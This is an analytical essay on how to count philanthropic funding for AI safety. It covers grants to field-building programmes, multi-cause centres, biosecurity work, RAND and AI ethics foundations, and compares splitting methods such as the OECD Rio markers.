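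80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also produced advice and podcasts on many other causes. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping the world handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It would do less community building for effective altruism and little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. It kept its old articles online, and its job board still lists other roles, though under stricter criteria.

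A coder could use either 2016 or 2025, but 2025 is the better date. The 2016 ranking shows what the staff thought most important, but it is weak evidence of where the money went. The effective altruism survey of late 2022, which a commenter quoted in the discussion of CEARCH's report, provides some evidence on that. Of the respondents who had found the movement through 80,000 Hours, 66% rated global poverty four or five out of five as a priority, compared with 68% of all respondents. For animal welfare, the figures were 36% and 42%. 80,000 Hours was therefore still bringing in many people who cared about other causes.

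Open Philanthropy classified its 2025 grant of $2.7 million for marketing as catastrophic-risk capacity building, as it had the twelve grants before it. The thirteen grants total $39.4 million. Five of them, worth $15.9 million, date from 2023, which is equal to more than a third of the $46 million McAleese counted from Open Philanthropy for that whole year.

Kairos alone has now received more than this. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving, and called it one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety field-building. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* lists Kairos's first grant as $886,285. Both awards came through the funder's catastrophic-risk capacity building work, so that label doesn't distinguish an organisation set up to bring people into AI safety from one that spent years advising on every cause.

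Even Kairos does some biosecurity work. It has taken over a series of workshops for people considering careers in AI safety or biosecurity, and it plans others for people interested in biosecurity. But its stated mission is to help society navigate transformative AI, and biosecurity looks like a small part of the budget. Counting only half the award would be inappropriate on that evidence, so a coder can count it in full and note the overlap.

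### Which community grants to count

The simplest rule is to count everything the funder labels as catastrophic-risk capacity building. This includes the MATS money that a search by the AI label misses. But it also includes $15.2 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on nuclear weapons policy as well as AI, and $4.9 million for EA Funds' Infrastructure Fund to regrant to effective-altruism projects. The rule leaves out MATS's other grants unless the coder also counts grants under the AI label.

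A narrower rule counts only programmes whose stated purpose is AI safety. A coder can apply it on the day the funder announces the grant. BlueDot qualifies because Good Ventures describes its mission as building the workforce needed to navigate transformative AI safely. The rule's main drawback is that it misses the general organisations that did much of the recruiting in earlier years. Coefficient Giving traces MATS to a $250,000 grant in 2019 for what was then a student side project, and the first MATS cohort had only five fellows. If a series excludes general organisations, some of the field-building growth it shows will come from specialised programmes taking over work that others already did.

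The two rules give quite different totals for the same nine grants:

| Grant | AI-specific programmes only ($ million) | Everything under the catastrophic-risk label ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, two cohorts (2024) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| MATS, research expenses with the AI label | 0.7 | 0 |
| BlueDot, three years (2025) | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Kairos, two years (2026) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 80,000 Hours, general support (October 2024) | 0 | 6.6 |
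| 80,000 Hours, marketing (2025) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Longview, general support (October 2024) | 0 | 15.2 |
| EA Funds, Infrastructure Fund | 0 | 4.9 |
| Probably Good (2024) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 82.4 | 108.4 |

The table counts the 2025 marketing grant as AI-specific, which is right only if the grant paid for work done after the change of strategy. The broader rule adds $26 million, all from the largest donor, so it can only raise that donor's share.

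### Counting by where participants end up

A third rule is to count the fraction of each grant equal to the proportion of participants who go on to work in AI safety. This seems the fairest way to treat an organisation that supports several causes, and MATS publishes enough data to try it.

utilistrutil (2024), in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, reports a survey of people from the first four cohorts. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, including independent researchers and interns. Applying that rate to the $3.38 million grant for two later cohorts gives $2.6 million.

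The 72 replies came from only 46% of alumni, which implies there were about 157 alumni. Around 56 respondents said they worked in the field. Depending on how many of the alumni who didn't reply also did, the fraction would be between 36% and 90%, and the counted sum between $1.2 million and $3.0 million. The true figures are probably closer to the upper ones, since MATS now reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But successful alumni may be more likely to answer. *Where do MATS alumni go?* acknowledges this problem in a later survey with 123 respondents.

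Some participants in training programmes would have entered the field anyway. MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and anyone that strong might have found another way in. On the other hand, fellows probably didn't have a full-time offer from a safety organisation, or they would have taken it instead of a temporary fellowship. Alumni surveys alone can't show how many would have entered without a programme. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of such programmes, notes that MATS has no comparison group and combines the answers "possibly" and "probably" when it reports what wouldn't have happened without the programme. The audit also mentions Chris Clay, who gathered more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships and asked publicly what proportion would have entered AI safety without one. According to the audit, nobody is known to have found out.

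BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates, from CVs and LinkedIn profiles, that 18 of the 342 people accepted onto the course, or 5%, already worked in AI safety. A coder can subtract those 18 from any later count of alumni in the field. This corrects the count only partly, because a CV doesn't show whether someone was already about to apply for a safety job when the course began.

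Kairos found about 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. It searched for them with an AI agent and then checked each one by hand. It believes its work was the main cause in a large fraction of cases. But working out what fraction of a grant to count as AI safety funding also requires the total number of participants, and one of the programmes, SPAR, expects to accept well over 500 people in its current round.

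If half of MATS's successful alumni would have entered the field without it, excluding them lowers the fraction from 78% to 39% and the counted sum to $1.3 million. This correction matters a great deal for judging whether MATS is a good use of money, but it shouldn't change a funding total. An alignment research grant is counted in full even if another laboratory would have made the same discovery. Money spent on alignment training for alumni who leave the field should also count, just as money spent on a failed experiment does.

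The fraction therefore makes little sense for a programme devoted to AI safety. It would suit 80,000 Hours before 2025 much better, but the coder would need to know how many of its readers took jobs in each cause because of its advice. The survey ratings above don't measure this, since they record opinions and one person can rate several causes highly.

People also disagree about which jobs count. A former large donor to 80,000 Hours, commenting on CEARCH's report, said that some people who prioritise AI still won't fund 80,000 Hours because they hold it responsible for many of the movement's members who work on AI capabilities. An 80,000 Hours employee replied that the organisation might be wrong about jobs at AI companies, and that its advice depends on the role. Even with perfect data on careers, a coder who counts all safety jobs at AI companies will get a higher fraction than one who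 excludes them.

For a general-purpose total, the AI-specific rule works best. The main figure can include grants to MATS, BlueDot and Kairos, as well as grants to 80,000 Hours from its 2025 change of strategy onwards. Earlier grants to 80,000 Hours and grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism belong in the flagged subtotal if the funder gave AI risk as one of its reasons. The 2017 grant to 80,000 Hours is excluded because the funder's stated aim was to support the effective altruism community. The coder can then use an outcome fraction to show how far the flagged subtotal might shrink, provided they publish the figures used to calculate it.

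### Lightcone and programmes that regrant

Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* lists the funder's other grants, including $4.5 million and $3 million in general support for Lightcone in 2022 and 2023. It names the recipient as Lighthaven, the event venue, but general support can also pay for the forum. Neither the venue nor the forum is only for AI safety, so these grants also belong in the flagged subtotal if the funder made them because of AI risk.

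Lightcone's newer activities need separate entries. Lightcone Commons, which it announced in July 2026, helps several donors choose grants together and expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports. That money goes to other projects, so it isn't spending on Lightcone. Donors pay an additional fee equal to 5% of the grant total, and Lightcone Commons keeps 3% of the total, or about $1.35 million on a $45 million round. The grants also need checking. One of them is $275,000 to Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, and its connection to AI safety isn't obvious. Lightcone also runs a fund, whose grants are core, for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off.

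BlueDot now also makes grants. By 1 November 2026 it had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants for AI safety and biosecurity, nearly all of them that year. In September, Coefficient Giving handed its career transition programme to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. The model rule excludes any part of that grant meant for regranting and counts BlueDot's own AI safety grants instead. BlueDot's grants average about $7,200, so coding a random sample to estimate the biosecurity share, then subtracting it, would be quicker than coding each one.

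## General existential-risk centres and biosecurity work

Some research centres study several threats to humanity, such as AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. A general grant to one of these centres is a multi-aim grant, and so is a biosecurity grant meant partly to address how AI could help attackers. A coder following the model rule flags such grants, but someone who needs a single figure has to use split counting, which includes only a fraction of each grant.

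### Ways to divide a grant

A coder can count a whole grant if its main purpose is AI safety and none of it otherwise. This all-or-nothing method is quick and works well when overcounts and undercounts cancel out, but they may not cancel out. If ten centres each receive a $1 million grant and spend 60% of their money on AI, the grants count as $10 million, although only $6 million went to AI. If the centres each spend 40% on AI, the grants count as zero, although $4 million went to AI.

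An equal split divides the grant evenly among the causes it serves. The coder needs only a list of causes, but the result depends on how finely the list separates them. If a centre works on AI, pandemics and nuclear war, one third of its grant counts as AI safety funding. If the coder merges pandemics and nuclear war into "other catastrophic risks", one half counts.

Splitting a centre's funding by staff or budget gives a closer estimate of how much goes to AI safety. Few centres publish a budget by cause, but many list their staff, and salaries are usually a research centre's main cost. Counting staff is less reliable for grantmakers, whose staff may handle very different amounts of money. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* attributes 18 of Longview Philanthropy's 37 staff to AI safety, or about half, but AI safety received about $60 million of the $75 million or more that Longview directed in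 2025, which is closer to 80%. The two shares are closer at Coefficient Giving, where about 36% of grantmaking staff work on AI teams and the AI fund made up a little under a third of 2025 giving.

A coder can also report bounds instead of choosing a fraction. The lower bound includes only grants that are clearly for AI safety, and the upper bound adds every grant that might be. This method best reflects the uncertainty when the records contain little detail, but a wide range may not be useful.

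### The Rio markers for climate aid

Aid agencies have had a similar problem for decades, because one forestry project can serve the climate, wildlife and local incomes. The OECD, which collects data on aid, asks donors to score each project against the aims of three UN environmental conventions. OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026) explains these scores, called Rio markers:

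- **Principal (2):** the donor would not have funded the project but for this objective.
- **Significant (1):** the project's documents state the objective, and it shaped the design, but the donor had other main reasons.
- **Not targeted (0):** somebody examined the project and found that it didn't pursue the objective in any significant way.
- **Blank:** nobody has assessed the project.

The scores depend on the project's purpose as stated in the documents, not on its results, as does the model rule for AI safety grants. The blank score is also useful because it separates unchecked projects from those that failed the check.

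A marker describes the aims of a whole project, so the markers don't measure exact amounts of climate finance, as the OECD points out. A project can have several markers. To calculate total climate aid, an analyst adds the projects marked for adapting to climate change to those marked for limiting it, then subtracts the projects that have both markers. The same database has a separate field for dividing a project's money among economic sectors, where donors can enter up to ten sector codes with percentages that must add up to 100%.

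Governments still have to turn the markers into money when they report climate finance to the UN, and they do it in different ways. OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients* (2024) covers thirty donors, of which twenty mainly use fixed percentages. For projects with a single climate marker, these include:

| Donor | Principal | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 100% | 30% |
| European Union, Norway, Sweden | 100% | 40% |
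| Germany, Japan, Spain | 100% | 50% |
| Switzerland | 85% | 50% |
| Czechia, Iceland, Poland, Slovenia | 100% | 100% |

A $10 million project with climate as a significant objective would therefore add $3 million to Canada's figure and $10 million to Poland's.

Donors that assess projects one by one often arrive at lower percentages. For significant objectives, the most common shares at France's main development agency are 22% and 23%, and Finland's are 10% and 20%. The Netherlands normally uses 40%, but it applied between 1% and 27% to some large programmes assessed separately. These figures give a coder reason to doubt that 50% is a cautious guess for a grant in which AI safety is a secondary aim. They don't prove that 40% is too high, because the donors fund different projects and the Dutch programmes were a small selection.

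### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants

One published tally applies bounds to a real list of AI safety grants. It covers 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for funding in 2025, each assigned to one or two causes based on a brief look at its website. The lower bound for a cause counts only grants to organisations that work mainly or entirely on it. The upper bound adds the full grants to organisations that have it as one of two causes.

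| Cause | Lower bound ($ thousand) | Upper bound ($ thousand) | Midpoint ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28,167 | 30,624 | 29,395 |
| Biosecurity | 2,254 | 2,879 | 2,567 |
| Other catastrophic risks | 30 | 292 | 161 |
| Everything else | 1,324 | 2,894 | 2,109 |
| Sum | 31,775 | 36,689 | 34,232 |

AI received between 82% and 89% of the $34.2 million. The range is narrow because organisations with a single cause received $31.8 million, leaving only about $2.5 million that could be counted under more than one cause. The AI range is also about $2.5 million wide, so every organisation with two causes had AI as one of them.

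The midpoint of $29.4 million is the same as splitting each two-cause grant equally, because it adds half of each one to the lower bound. This works only with two causes. If a grant served three, each cause's midpoint would include half of it, and the midpoints would add up to one and a half times the grant. Adding the upper bounds together also overcounts, because the sum of $36.7 million includes every two-cause grant twice.

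Using the aid donors' percentages would make little difference here, because most of the funder's grants have a single cause. If AI counts as a significant objective for all the two-cause organisations, a 30% coefficient gives $28.9 million and a 50% coefficient gives the midpoint again.

The true range is probably wider, though, because the tally counts an organisation's whole grant under AI if AI is its main work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists general support for Lightcone Infrastructure, the forecasting platform Metaculus, the Center for Humane Technology and the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. All four do some work outside AI safety. Their grants total $3.3 million, more than all the money the tally lists under two causes, so it must have placed at least one of them under a single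 cause. If it placed all four under AI, a stricter lower bound would be $24.9 million.

The upper bound for AI may also be too low. The tally's lower bound for biosecurity, $2,254,000, equals the sum of the grants to SecureBio ($754,000) and SecureDNA ($1.5 million), so the tally seems to count both as biosecurity only. SecureBio also tests AI models, and adding its grant raises the upper bound for AI to $31.4 million. Even with both changes, AI's share stays between 73% and 92%.

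Matching pledges create a bigger uncertainty than the split among causes. They made up about $9.7 million of the recommended money, and the fund pays them only if other donors also give. A coder who counts payments instead of commitments could therefore get a much lower total, however the money is split among causes.

Some of the fund's grants need no split because they are restricted to one part of an organisation. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that works on several causes, received four grants totalling $1,091,000. Three, totalling $925,000, were for AI teams or projects that it hosts. The fourth was $166,000 for a team that studies broader questions about how to compare causes. A coder who looks only at the receiving charity would have to estimate the AI share, even though it can be calculated from the grant list.

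### Judging an organisation by its last two years

The tally is based only on what each organisation did in the previous two years, partly to save time and partly because many grantees had recently moved into AI. This is better than relying on an organisation's reputation or founding mission, but it assumes that new money will pay for the same mix of work as before, so it undercounts AI funding when organisations are moving towards AI. If a centre spent nothing on AI two years ago, half its budget last year and all of it this year, the tally would count 25% of its new grant as AI funding, when the true share is 100%.

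Classifying old grants by an organisation's current work can overstate past AI safety funding. An organisation that now works only on AI may have spent its 2019 grant on nuclear war. For a series covering several years, the coder should judge each grant by what the organisation was working on around the time of the grant.

The same caution applies to a whole fund, whose AI safety share can vary from year to year. McAleese's two-thirds estimate for the Long-Term Future Fund gives about $4.4 million for AI safety in 2023. Over the fund's lifetime, he estimated that only half went to AI safety, about $10 million of $20 million, which implies a share of about 42% in the other years. Applying two thirds to the lifetime total would give $13.3 million, a third more than his estimate.

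A rough fraction is good enough for a small fund. If the true share in 2023 was 57% or 77% instead of 67%, the estimate was off by less than $0.7 million. The same ten-point error on $1 billion would be $100 million, so large funders need to classify each grant individually.

### The methods applied to one centre

The Future of Humanity Institute shows how far the methods' results can differ. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. It studied AI safety and governance, biosecurity and general questions about humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $2.0 million was for general support, so the grant's title doesn't show how to divide the money among these subjects.

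Suppose the institute had 20 researchers at the time, of whom nine worked on AI, four on biosecurity and seven on general questions. These staff numbers are invented, but the grant is real.

| Method | Amount counted as AI safety ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Main purpose, if that means the largest cause | 2.0 |
| Main purpose, if that means more than half the work | 0 |
| Equal split between three areas | 0.67 |
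| Staff working on AI, out of all 20 | 0.90 |
| Staff working on AI, out of the 13 with a specific cause | 1.38 |
| Significant objective, at 40% | 0.80 |
| Bounds, with general researchers left out or all included | 0.90–1.60 |

General researchers are the hardest staff to classify. Their work on how to compare risks, for example, may help AI safety without being about AI. Leaving them out of the calculation divides their cost between AI and biosecurity in proportion to the other staff, as an accountant might divide rent. This method suits a receptionist better than a philosopher whose research is a separate output.

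A coder could reasonably report $0.9 million, with an upper bound of $1.6 million. But the choice has little effect on any total that includes the $30 million grant to OpenAI. For the four 2017 grants listed earlier, removing the institute completely raises OpenAI's share of the total only from 83% to 88%. Old staff lists are worth looking for when a centre received a large fraction of the year's money; otherwise the bounds are enough.

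The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside the institute and later became independent. In 2025 it received its own grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A funding series that includes the centre but leaves out the institute would show growth in governance funding that partly reflects existing work moving from one organisation to the other.

Lower and upper bounds also work for grants to broad advocacy groups such as Global Shield and Good Ancestors Policy. Open Philanthropy funded both under the same AI label, giving Good Ancestors Policy $580,236, and a coder can count both grants in the upper bound only.

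### Which biosecurity grants concern AI

Biosecurity is work to prevent or contain dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. It overlaps with AI safety because AI models might help someone design or produce a biological weapon. One way to classify a biosecurity grant is to apply the OECD's test for a principal objective and consider whether the funder would have made the grant if AI could not help anyone do this.

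Grants for testing what AI models can do in biology belong in an AI safety count. Open Philanthropy placed two small grants to SecureBio under AI risk: $37,000 to improve AI benchmarks and $18,548 for a dashboard of AI models' biological capabilities. SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation, so a coder who classifies grants by recipient would probably miss both.

A donor outside the usual AI safety databases made a much larger grant for similar work. In 2026 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). The researchers will examine how closely AI models' benchmark scores match what the models can do in a real biology laboratory. This matters for safety because a model might answer exam questions well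 and still give an attacker little practical help. The grant is about 60 times as large as SecureBio's two AI-labelled grants combined, and including it would slightly lower Coefficient Giving's share.

Defences against biological attacks are harder to code. SecureDNA, for example, screens orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers can refuse dangerous ones. Such screening would be worth having without AI, but AI may make it more urgent. A coder should flag a grant for this work if the funder names AI-assisted attacks as a reason, and leave it out otherwise. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $1.5 million for SecureDNA was for general support, so a coder would need further evidence of that reason to flag it.

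Pandemic work with no stated link to AI is left out of the count. One example is the $141,222 that Open Philanthropy gave the Council on Strategic Risks for a biosecurity fellowship in 2024. Open Philanthropy listed another fellowship grant under both biosecurity and AI risk, and its placements included the Brookings Institution and the US health department. That grant should be flagged and, if the list of fellows gives their subjects, split according to how many fellows work on each.

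An objection to this approach is that two identical projects can get different codes. If one funder buys air filters to stop pandemics and another buys them to stop AI-assisted pandemics, only the second purchase counts, although the filters work equally well against both. The OECD accepts this consequence for climate aid. A project to help a health system cope with diseases that climate change makes more common can get the climate marker, but a project that treats the same diseases without reference to climate change can't.

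Classifying biosecurity grants by their stated purpose is better than counting all biosecurity work that might help against an AI-assisted attack, provided that the coder gives biosecurity its own subtotal. The broader rule would include much of the world's spending on vaccines and disease surveillance, and the total would no longer be a good measure of AI safety funding.

### RAND's gifts in 2023

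In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work it classified as AI risk, and in May it made a separate gift for biosecurity. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* put the second gift at $10 million and noted that biosecurity overlaps closely with concerns about AI-designed weapons. RAND's spokesperson also discussed the two gifts together when he denied that the money had influenced RAND's recommendations.

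Good Ventures records its emerging technology and biosecurity grants to RAND separately. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) says the April money went to a technology policy training programme and a research fund on emerging technology and security. *RAND Corporation — Biosecurity Policy* (2023) doesn't mention AI. It describes research on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and training for people who want to enter the field.

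The April gift counts under the model rule because the funder made it as part of its work on AI risk, but it needs a flag because "emerging technology" can cover more than AI. The May gift does not count. The strongest evidence for including some of it is that Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, testified to a Senate panel that September about existential risks from AI, especially in connection with biosecurity. But his testimony doesn't show which gift, if any, paid for his work.

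The recorded size of the biosecurity gift has also changed. An earlier copy of Open Philanthropy's record lists $14 million, while the Good Ventures record now lists $16.5 million, still dated May 2023. AI's share of the two gifts combined is therefore 35% using Politico's figure and 25% using the latest one. A coder who used Politico's figure would undercount the biosecurity gift by $6.5 million, which is more than the whole AI gift. Saving a dated copy of each record makes such changes easier to trace.

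A third gift shows that even the funder's programme may not be enough to determine whether a grant counts as AI safety funding. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists $10.5 million, recommended in October by Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. RAND's president divided the money among several initiatives, including the technology policy training programme, the research fund, a graduate school and a new centre for China studies. If only the training programme and the research fund count, and each of the four initiatives received the same amount, at most $5.25 million went to AI safety. The actual division could be quite different, so the AI safety share could be anywhere from zero to $10.5 million.

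By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund restricted its 2025 grant of $1,022,000 to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The money therefore cannot fund a graduate school or general China research elsewhere in RAND, but the centre's work may still cover more than AI.

### The Frontier Model Forum's biosecurity awards

The AI Safety Fund pays for research on advanced AI models. Its backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and two other foundations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that together received more than $5 million. The grants followed calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

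Two of the projects are explicitly about biological threats. Faculty AI is automating attempts to elicit biosecurity risks from models, and the California Institute of Technology is using AI to detect certain protein-based threats. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. FutureHouse's benchmarks for AI-driven experiments may also belong in this group.

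AI plays different roles in these projects. Faculty AI and SecureBio are testing AI systems as a possible source of danger, so their grants clearly count. The California project uses AI to detect the threat. It still fits the fund's purpose, but a coder should flag it because better detection would also help against weapons designed without AI.

The announcement gives no amounts for individual projects. If the 11 projects received equal amounts, each got about $455,000, and the four possible biosecurity awards total about $1.8 million. Only the California award is in real doubt, so the disputed amount is probably about half a million dollars.

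Part of the fund came from AI companies, whose spending falls outside a count of philanthropic grants, but the announcement doesn't give each backer's contribution. The coder should therefore put the fund on a separate line and should not count Schmidt Sciences' or Tallinn's contributions to it again elsewhere.

### The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme

The OpenAI Foundation could soon make biosecurity a much larger part of this dispute. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, describes a programme to help society withstand the risks of AI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who leads the programme, says that the company's early team saw technical alignment as the main problem, but that he and his colleagues now consider it only one part. The programme begins with four areas:

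- **Bio-resilience** aims to prevent engineered pandemics, detect outbreaks early and improve protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments.
- **Cyber-resilience** helps organisations with few resources to defend important systems.
- **AI model safety** covers alignment research, independent testing and ways to verify that models are safe in use.
- **AI's impact on young people** begins with research on learning, development and human connection.

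AI model safety is the only area that nearly every count would include. Bio-resilience also passes a stated-purpose rule, because Zaremba gives AI-assisted biological attacks as the reason for it. But he plans to favour defences that work against many pathogens, so a large share of the money could pay for equipment that a public health agency would buy anyway. Bio-resilience grants should count with a flag, as should cyber-resilience grants meant to prevent severe harm from AI. Most research on young people's learning and development wouldn't pass a test based on severe harm.

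Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but he didn't say how much would go to each of the four areas. An equal split would put about $32.5 million into AI model safety and $97.5 million into the three areas that could pass the model rule, though nothing suggests the Foundation split the money equally.

A grant list would settle most of this, but the OpenAI Foundation hadn't published one by 1 November 2026, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. It does publish lists for other programmes. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million from the People-First AI Fund to explore how AI can help American communities. Despite the fund's name, none of that money belongs in an AI safety count.

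News reports can't fill the gap unless they identify the funder. Teraz.sk's *OpenAI podporí výskum proti zneužitiu AI na výrobu biologických zbraní* (August 2026), a Slovak news report, says OpenAI will support research to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons. The money is not a philanthropic grant if the company is paying, and it may already be part of the $130 million if the Foundation is.

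The Foundation's wider promises are even less suitable for a count of AI safety funding. It expects to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes within a year, and $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research over a longer period. According to the *Bulletin*, Inside Philanthropy reported in September that the Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes but had paid out only about $200 million.

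Coefficient Giving accounts for 54% of the *Bulletin*'s estimates for 2026 if all $250 million from the Foundation counts as AI safety funding. Its share rises to 56% if three quarters of that money counts, and to 60% if only a quarter does. Until the Foundation names its grantees, a coder should list the $250 million on a separate line and report Coefficient Giving's share both with and without it.

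## AI ethics and fairness

Several large American foundations fund work on AI but seldom appear in counts of AI safety funding. They mostly pay for work on harm from systems that companies and governments already use, including discrimination, loss of privacy, surveillance, worse working conditions and decisions for which no one is accountable. McAleese and Weiss-Blatt exclude this work. Including it raises the total and lowers the largest donor's share, because nearly all the money comes from other donors.

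### What the grants pay for

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) lists some of the faults researchers have documented: face-analysis systems with higher error rates for some groups, a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients, and language models biased against speakers of certain dialects. Ethics grants pay people to find such faults and press for changes.

The Ford Foundation's technology programme supports policy research, litigation and campaigns against biased algorithms and pervasive surveillance. The MacArthur Foundation's programme focuses on evaluations and audits. Sears and Castleberry, who work on the MacArthur programme, explain that an audit, unlike most evaluations, usually checks a system against set standards or regulations. Other grants go to journalists who investigate AI and to groups that help workers influence how employers use it.

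### The funders and their totals

The foundations' own figures cover different things:

- **Ford:** Ford Foundation's *U.S. and International Strategy* lists an annual budget of $14 million for the technology programme, and $7 million under "international". The figures are undated but probably come from 2020–2022. They also cover broadband access and net neutrality.
- **MacArthur:** MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* describes the audit programme without giving a total. MacArthur has separately announced $10 million in AI grants, discussed below.
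- **Omidyar Network:** Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million for the responsible development of generative AI.
- **Patrick J. McGovern Foundation:** Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) reports $73.5 million to 144 organisations in 2024. The 2025 figure was more than $75 million, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025).
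- **Mozilla Foundation:** Mozilla belongs to two coalitions that have announced joint totals, but neither announcement gives Mozilla's part.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's figures are the largest, but much of the money helps charities use AI. Devex mentions farming advice and forecasts for medical relief, and the foundation's *Our Grants* includes $500,000 for emergency dispatch. Such grants shouldn't be counted as ethics or safety funding.

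Adding up the announcements would also count some money more than once. In 2023 ten foundations said they were collectively contributing over $200 million to reduce AI harms and promote responsible use, according to the Ford Foundation. Six of the ten, including Omidyar, later joined the Humanity AI coalition. Omidyar also took part in a $25 million commitment with the Kapor Foundation and the San Francisco Foundation, described in San Francisco Foundation's *National Funders Commit $25 Million to Center Equity in AI* (2024). A single Omidyar grant could therefore appear in up to four totals. (The San Francisco Foundation's web address uses the initials SFF, which coders may know as the Survival and Flourishing Fund.)

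Some totals also include money that isn't philanthropic. Current AI, a partnership for AI in the public interest, started with $400 million, more than three times McAleese's total for 2024. But the MacArthur Foundation reports that governments and technology companies joined foundations in launching it, so a coder would need to know how much each group gave.

### Humanity AI's $500 million

In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and Mozilla, launched Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation called it a $500 million, five-year initiative, and Humanity AI (2026) repeated both figures in September 2026. That averages $100 million a year, but it is a pledge for future grants. The partners make some of these grants themselves and call them "aligned". Others come from a pooled fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors.

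Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* covers $8 million for named recipients and $10 million for a future open call, so its headline overstates what the pooled fund had awarded. The Mellon Foundation's copy of the announcement is dated 12 May 2026. Of the $8 million, ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Distributed AI Research Institute. The other $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society to give communities a say in how AI is built and used. Applications for the open call closed on 21 October, and a coder can classify that money only when the winners are known.

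The MacArthur Foundation reports that its $10 million consists of aligned grants to eight organisations. Together with the pooled grants, this brings the total with named recipients to $18 million, or 3.6% of the promised sum. This is a different $18 million from the one in the headline. The total is higher if other partners have made aligned grants, but they don't seem to have published a combined list.

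Humanity AI's $500 million covers more than ethics and fairness. Its five priorities are democracy, education, culture, labour and security, and one of its first grants supports a project on art, technology and how people remember. A coder should therefore enter the named grants one by one and leave out the $500 million total.

### One field or two

People on both sides say their priorities differ, so a merged total would hide a choice that the donors made deliberately. Sears and Castleberry complain that AI company leaders alternate between presenting AI as a cure for the world's problems and as a threat to humanity's future, and say MacArthur will fund work against "real-world harms". Axios' *Scoop* (2023) described Omidyar's $30 million as putting immediate risks ahead of existential ones. On the other side, FLI co-founder Max Tegmark said in 2023 that after extinction "all these other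 issues cease to even matter", as Silva and Oduro report.

Combining AI safety and AI ethics grants into one total would hide the evidence needed to test one of the main complaints about AI safety, that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. They also describe a complaint about AI ethics, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for engineers to act on.

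Those who favour a single field reply that AI safety and AI ethics share methods and political aims. Interpretability could help auditors learn why a system discriminates, and both fields look for ways to make complex systems accountable. The 2023 group of foundations listed interpretability among its aims. In policy, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which includes more than 50 organisations and whose founders include a co-founder of FLI, wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair".

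Another objection is that a narrow definition of safety favours one school of thought. Silva and Oduro argue that it determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose as mere bias. They point out that most AI companies' safety frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's cover it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (2023) argues that unfair AI could contribute to the collapse of society if people hand it too many critical functions.

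Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020–2025 by keyword and found that only 9.5% matched terms from both AI safety and AI ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, but 51% of those authors matched terms from both fields somewhere in their work. The published collaboration rates fit a network with only two groups, so the 83.1% figure seems to exclude these mixed authors or assign them to one field. Researchers are probably less sharply divided than that figure suggests.

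Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers, of which 2,182 were about safety and 4,226 about ethics:

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
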